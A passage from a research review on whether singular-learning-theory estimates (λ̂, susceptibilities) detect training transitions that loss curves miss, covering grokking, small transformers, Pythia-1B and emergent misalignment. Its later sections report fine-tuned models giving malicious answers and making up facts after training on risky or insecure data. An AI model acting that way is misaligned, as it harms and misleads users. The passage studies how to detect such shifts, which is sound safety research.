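Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, studied this decline by measuring how six parts of the network responded to changes in the starting states. Early in phase 3, starting states that the phase 2 policy had handled well formed a separate cluster. Over ten runs, the clusters moved closer together as λ̂ fell, and the spread of the susceptibilities shrank about sevenfold. The researchers suggest that the network began phase 3 with a simpler routine for the familiar states and gradually merged it with the rest.

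Another test complicates this account. The researchers changed the network's activations to push the mouse away from the cheese, and this was harder for some directions of travel than for others. That difference persisted to the end of training, even though the clusters had largely merged. The researchers acknowledge that the network may have reorganised without becoming simpler.

The network's growing certainty could also contribute to the decline. The network turns scores for the four moves into probabilities with a softmax, which never gives a wrong move a probability of exactly zero, so, as with separable preferences, no finite weights minimize the regret. If a wrong move costs 1 and the right move's score lead grows from 3 to 6, the regret falls only from 0.047 to 0.002, but its slope becomes 18 times smaller. The same random perturbation of the weights then raises the regret less, and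 λ̂ can fall without the network becoming simpler.

An intervention gave clearer support for susceptibilities. In phase 1, a few starting states had susceptibilities that stood out from those of otherwise similar states. Removing these few from training reduced the share of runs that reached phase 3 from 91% to 67%, while removing their mirror images instead reduced it only to 89%. From the states that stood out, the phase 1 policy takes the mouse to a square next to the cheese, so someone who knew the game might have chosen them without susceptibilities. The researchers also tried informally to steer phase 3 by reweighting the starting states, but got no clear results.

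### From a gridworld to a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is simpler than the gridworld in that no environment changes with each action. The model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets one score. Elliott and colleagues argue that their framework covers this case, with changes to the prompts or rewards replacing changes to the starting states, but they have not tested it on a language model.

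The penalty for leaving the reference model changes the mathematics. The gridworld theorem assumes that an episode's reward does not depend on the policy's own probabilities, but the KL penalty does. If π* is the best model under the penalised objective, a short calculation gives

regret = α · KL(π ‖ π*)

The regret is thus a divergence from a fixed target, which is close to the supervised case. If the language model can match π* exactly, λ is the same as for supervised fine-tuning on responses drawn from π*, because the two losses differ by at most a constant factor near the match. The target gives positive probability to every response the reference could produce, so a finite minimum can exist, unlike in the gridworld.

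With a weak penalty, that minimum may be too flat to detect. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With a penalty weight of α = 1, the best model writes the worse response 27% of the time. With α = 0.1, it does so about once in 22,000 attempts, and the loss is almost as flat as for separable preferences.

Estimating the regret is also harder. There are too many possible responses to enumerate, so each sampler step needs either new responses from the perturbed model or a reweighting of old ones. The weight of an old response is a product of one probability ratio per token. If the logarithms of these ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, then 1,000 old responses of 300 tokens each are only about as informative as 50 new ones.

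Larger perturbations make this much worse. Ji and colleagues warn that in Pythia-1B, standard localisation lets the sampler move each weight by several times the weight's own size, which changes the model's predictions. When they made localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the distance penalty. Elliott and colleagues suggest replacing the regret with a quantity that takes less compute, such as a learned estimate of future reward or something similar to a per-token loss.

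### Published models without published measurements

Suitable language models already exist. In July 2026 Timaeus, a non-profit that works on singular learning theory, listed a model on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, with "pythia1b", "sentiment-neg" and "grpo" in its name. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one against the group's average. The name suggests that Timaeus trained Pythia-1B to write negative text. Timaeus also listed 70-million-parameter Pythia models with names ending in "sft" and "rm", apparently a supervised model and a reward model.

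The listing contains only names, and a limited search found no LLC or susceptibility results for these models or any other language model trained with DPO or reinforcement learning. The fall in effective rank during the reinforcement learning stage of Tülu 3.1 concerns activations, so it is not such a result. A study of the GRPO model would at least have a baseline, because Ji and colleagues measured the local geometry of all 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers in Pythia-1B at each of its 154 public pretraining checkpoints, although only on a bracket-matching task.

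## Do the estimates register transitions that loss curves miss?

A developer who already has the loss curve gains from λ̂ or χ only if they show something that the curve does not. A hidden transition should therefore meet three conditions:

- λ̂ or χ changes by more than repeated estimates at one checkpoint differ, and faster than in the rest of the run.
- The training loss and the held-out loss both change smoothly over the same steps.
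- An independent measurement of behaviour or mechanism changes at about the same time.

The last condition matters because sampler error, or a slope at the checkpoint, can also make λ̂ jump.

Loss curves can hide changes because they average over tokens. If a new ability lowers the loss by 1 nat on 1% of tokens, the average falls by only 0.01. Averaging also makes λ̂ less sensitive to such changes. Suppose the ability depends on a direction with a curvature of 10 on those tokens and zero on all others. The average loss then has a curvature of 0.1 in that direction, and with the Pythia settings (nβ = 30 and γ = 300) the direction's contribution to λ̂ drops from 0.25 to 0.005. Its contribution to the theoretical λ is not reduced. An estimate on general text could easily miss such a change, so the choice of evaluation data matters here too.

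### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues used λ̂ to divide the training of the 3-million-parameter language model into stages. They smoothed the λ̂ curve and looked for plateaus, where its slope against the logarithm of the training step was close to zero. Each plateau became a boundary, which gave five stages, LM1 to LM5. They then looked for changes in the model that coincided with each stage:

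| Stage | Training steps | What the model learned | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | To predict from the current token alone | Predictions came closest to the actual frequencies of token pairs near the end of the stage |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | To use token positions and common sequences of three or four tokens | Removing position information began to hurt, and loss on common sequences improved |
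| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | The first half of the induction circuit | Two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | The second half of the induction circuit | Two second-layer heads began to match repeated sequences, and the model learned more from its context |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | Unknown | No significant change found |

λ̂ fell during LM3, even though the model was building a new circuit. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible, but they have no firm explanation. LM5 is about two-thirds of the run, and what happened in it remains unexplained. Their checks were not exhaustive: *Embryology of a Language Model* later used susceptibility maps to find the structure for counting spaces, which partly took shape during LM2 and LM3.

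The stages are also coarse. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together during LM2, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. λ̂ did not separate this early coordination from everything else the model was learning in that stage.

A second experiment comes closer to showing a transition that the loss curve misses. Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to solve linear regression problems from examples in its context. It did this well by step 40,000. From then until step 320,000, it kept improving on typical problems but got worse on problems with unusually large inputs. Over the same period, λ̂ fell markedly and many weights in the final normalisation layer went to zero. The researchers conjecture that these zeroed weights explain part of the fall, because the output no longer depends on many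 of the parameters around them. Hessian-based statistics did not show clear stage boundaries.

The ordinary loss improved while behaviour on unusual inputs deteriorated, which resembles what worries developers about fine-tuning. However, the change took 280,000 steps, so it was more a slow drift than a sudden transition. A loss curve on large inputs would also have revealed it, but only if a developer had thought to test them.

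### Before, during and after grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and performs badly on new ones. It generalises to new examples only after much more training, when the training loss is already near zero.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tracks λ̂ during grokking in a two-layer network learning addition modulo 53, averaging the results over 100 random seeds. λ̂ peaked after the network memorised the training set, then fell as accuracy on new examples rose. It kept falling for a while after that accuracy reached its maximum, then levelled off. The sampler used only training data, yet λ̂ carried information about generalisation that the training loss did not.

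A developer with a validation set would not have needed λ̂ to detect this transition, though. Cullen and colleagues point out that λ̂ closely mirrored the validation loss, so the transition fails the condition that the held-out loss be smooth. They also estimated the trace of the Hessian, a simpler measure of total curvature, and it was enough to show the transition. The trace peaked and fell with λ̂ until grokking was over, then rose while λ̂ continued to fall.

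The theory in the same paper does not fully explain the fall. For a network with 1,024 hidden units, its formulas give λ of at most 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for a typical generalising one, which suggests a rise instead. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula holds the hidden weights fixed while the generalising formula lets every weight vary. Under the paper's theory, the generalising value could be lower if the trained network effectively uses fewer hidden units, but it would have to use no more than 343 of the 1,024 to get below 27,136.

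In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether the theory could predict how long grokking takes, hypothesising that the waiting time depends exponentially on the change in free energy between the memorising and generalising solutions. Of 500 networks trained on the same modular addition task, 168 grokked, and Lakkapragada estimated λ for each before and after grokking. The fitted line sloped in the expected direction, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in waiting time (low R²).

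A repeat with 60 small networks that pass through several transitions was inconclusive. The slope of the fitted line changed sign depending on how Lakkapragada identified transitions in the loss curve. In a side experiment on a different regression problem, a wide network that memorised the data had a lower λ estimate than a compact model that generalised, so a low λ does not necessarily mean that a model generalises.

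### Evidence from a pretrained language model

Ji and colleagues worked at a more realistic scale. They intervened on Pythia-1B's components to identify the circuit that the model uses to match brackets, then compared the circuit with their measurements of local geometry. Their simplest geometric measure was the Fisher trace, which describes how quickly the model's predictions change when its weights move slightly in random directions.

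When a component's Fisher trace changed between neighbouring checkpoints, the task's dependence on that component tended to change too (median partial rank correlation 0.51), and the result was similar on new inputs. Much of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. An estimated count of constrained directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to individual components. It tracked changes in their importance across the whole model, but not the continued growth of a component that was already part of the circuit.

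Geometry and mechanism are thus related in a billion-parameter language model, which is encouraging. But Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually and only partially, so the study had no sharp transition to detect. As in other cases, a measure of curvature also accounts for much of the result, and Ji and colleagues argue that claims for singular learning theory at this scale need to be checked against such a measure.

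### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment is the most promising case for finding a fine-tuning transition that loss curves miss, because researchers can measure the change in behaviour without looking at the weights. A limited search of preprints found no LLC or susceptibility estimates taken over the course of a fine-tuning run that produces emergent misalignment. Researchers have tried several other signals that take less compute.

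In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-1 adapter and reported a sharp transition during training. They linked the transition to a peak in the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and to a change in the direction in which the adapter's weights were moving.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They trained rank-1 and rank-32 adapters on 6,000 financial questions, each with a risky and a safe answer, and alternated between the two kinds of answer. To detect a turn at a given step, they compared two vectors from the current weights, one to the weights five steps earlier and one to the weights five steps later. The cosine between them is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they have doubled back.

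The models became misaligned, but the internal signals were unreliable. The rank-1 adapter's direction turned sharply near step 200 of the first phase, and Rao and colleagues saw no relation between this turn and misalignment. In later phases the direction oscillated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient norm had one isolated spike near step 200, which they regard as spurious, and further spikes when they switched datasets. However, the paper appears to compare the turn in the rank-1 run with misalignment scores from the rank-32 run, which weakens its evidence against a link.

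Behavioural tests are another option. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) tested adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct every two steps during training on bad medical or mathematical answers. In the medical runs, they report that the model began to make up facts 18 to 22 checkpoints before it began to give malicious answers. This lead is hard to reconcile with their other figures, which show made-up facts increasing from step 2 and malicious answers appearing at steps 14 to 16, a gap of about seven checkpoints. In the mathematical runs, made-up facts became common but malicious answers stayed below 1%, so the made-up facts would have been a false alarm.

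Common measures of misalignment can make a gradual change look sudden. Rao and colleagues counted a coherent answer as misaligned if a judge model scored its alignment below 30 out of 100. Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, and their average falls steadily from 50 to 40, 30 and 20 over four checkpoints. The share of answers below 30 then rises from 2% to 16%, 50% and 84%.

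A continuous measure avoids this problem. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses fixed pairs of harmful and harmless answers and calculates how much fine-tuning increases the difference in log-likelihood between the harmful answer and the harmless one. In three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, this difference rose on nine of ten validation pairs. The models gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of open-ended prompts. The paper compares only the original and fine-tuned models, but a researcher could calculate the shift at every checkpoint without generating text.

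### Is there anything for the loss to miss?

Two studies give conflicting evidence. In one, Zhang and colleagues compared learning-rate schedules and recorded the largest gap between two runs where one had both lower loss and better alignment than the other. This gap shrank roughly as a power law in the number of evaluation questions, so at least some apparent departures from the loss curve are noise in the behavioural test.

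Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code using adapters of 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds for each. Held-out loss fell steadily as rank increased, but misalignment rose until a rank of around 50 and then declined. Cundy suggests that a small adapter cannot learn much about insecure code and instead amplifies a general malicious character that the model already contains, whereas a large adapter can learn the task itself.

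If this pattern is real, a lower loss does not always mean more misalignment. But the rate was only about 2%, and most of the effect came from two questions. Cundy also had to compress the model to 4-bit precision for ranks above 192, which might have changed its behaviour. The experiment compares finished models, so it does not show a transition during training. An LLC estimate could not easily settle the matter either, because an adapter's rank changes its λ even when the learned function is the same.

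An LLC estimate would have to provide something that signals requiring less computation lack. It could date the change more accurately than the gradient norm, which developers can record during training with almost no extra computation. It could also help distinguish a reorganised solution from one that has merely become more confident. Hoogland and colleagues see generality as its main attraction, because it can reveal a change before anyone knows what to test for. That would help a developer who doesn't know which unwanted behaviour a dataset will produce. However, the gradient norm has the same advantage, so generality alone does not justify the extra computation.

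### Hindsight, learning rates and seeds

A researcher who looks for matching events after seeing the λ̂ curve will probably find some. Schreiber and Goldstein saved eight checkpoints per run. If λ̂ and a behavioural score each had their largest change at a random one of those checkpoints, the two changes would fall within one checkpoint of each other 34% of the time. With ten independent scores to choose from, at least one would match about 98% of the time. Lakkapragada's unstable result shows that the definition of a transition can matter just as much.

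The stages in the small language model are less vulnerable to this objection than they may seem, because Hoogland and colleagues used a fixed rule to find the plateaus, other researchers had already described the induction circuit, and further training runs divided into similar stages. But Hoogland and colleagues chose how to check the stages after finding them, and only a prediction made in advance can fully answer the objection.

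λ̂ may also jump because the learning rate has just reached its maximum or because the optimiser tends towards a different kind of solution. In networks that had grokked, *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) found a thirtyfold difference in the restricted LLC of one block between solutions trained with SGD and with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights. The paper relates the difference to the compression that this weight decay produces. In an adapter run, λ̂ also tends to rise as the update grows from zero, whatever the adapter is learning.

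A control run with the same schedule on harmless data addresses much of this, but the control data must be chosen carefully. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, the safe answers were originally much longer than the risky ones, and a misaligned model seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples and then resist further misalignment. Once they made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again. A researcher can also move the learning-rate warm-up to a later step. If the jump in λ̂ moves with it and the change in behaviour does not, the schedule caused the jump.

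The last worry is that a single run may be a fluke. This is serious for emergent misalignment, since most of the models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not become misaligned in both of their runs. More seeds help, but averaging them can hide a transition. If ten runs each jump at a different step, their average rises smoothly. It is better to find the transition in each run separately and then compare the times. The grokking study by Cullen and colleagues has the most convincing number of seeds, but its averaged curves cannot show whether λ̂ peaked before generalisation in every run.

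### A test that could fail

The paired financial data offer a practical way to put the claim at risk. Before the main experiment, the researchers would use a few pilot runs to choose the sampler settings and a rule for identifying a transition in λ̂, then discard those runs. The test itself could go as follows:

1. Fine-tune ten copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on risky answers, with different seeds, and ten on safe answers of similar length. Mix different amounts of safe data into the ten risky runs so that they become misaligned at different times. If they all changed at step 200, always guessing 200 would be a perfect prediction.
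2. Estimate λ̂ for the adapter every 25 steps. Rebalance its factors first, and measure the loss against the checkpoint's own predictions on a fixed set of prompts, which removes the slope.
3. Use the chosen rule to write down one transition time for each run, or "none", before anyone tests the model's behaviour. Do the same with the gradient norm, the training loss and the held-out loss.
4. Have a second team measure behaviour at the same checkpoints, without access to the predictions. The main score would be the change in preference for fixed harmful answers, supplemented by open-ended questions. The team would date the transition by the fastest change in the score, and record "none" if a smooth curve fits equally well.
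5. Compare the errors in steps. If λ̂ and the gradient norm were equally good, λ̂ would be closer in at least nine of ten runs only about 1% of the time. It would do so in at least eight about 5.5% of the time, so nine is a reasonable threshold.

The financial data suit this test better than insecure code does. With 400 answers per checkpoint, a misalignment rate of 2% means eight bad answers, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points even if the answers are independent. That is too imprecise to date the change. A rate near 30% has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is much smaller relative to the rate and makes the signal clearer.

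An early-warning rule can use only the checkpoints saved so far. Hoogland and colleagues could smooth the whole λ̂ curve before locating plateaus, but a developer in the middle of a run cannot know that λ̂ is about to level off.

With runs of 700 steps, the test needs 560 estimates. Urdshals and colleagues reported 3.5 hours per estimate for a model of similar size, which would bring the total to 1,960 GPU-hours without repeats. The test could start with three risky runs and three controls, and stop there if λ̂ does no better than the gradient norm.

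The claim would fail if λ̂ indicated transitions as often in the safe runs as in the risky ones, or if it showed the timing of the change no more accurately than the gradient norm. If the loss curves showed the timing as accurately as λ̂, the transition would not be hidden. If behaviour changed smoothly in all ten risky runs, there would be no transition to find, which would support Zhang and colleagues' view that misalignment mostly grows as the loss falls.
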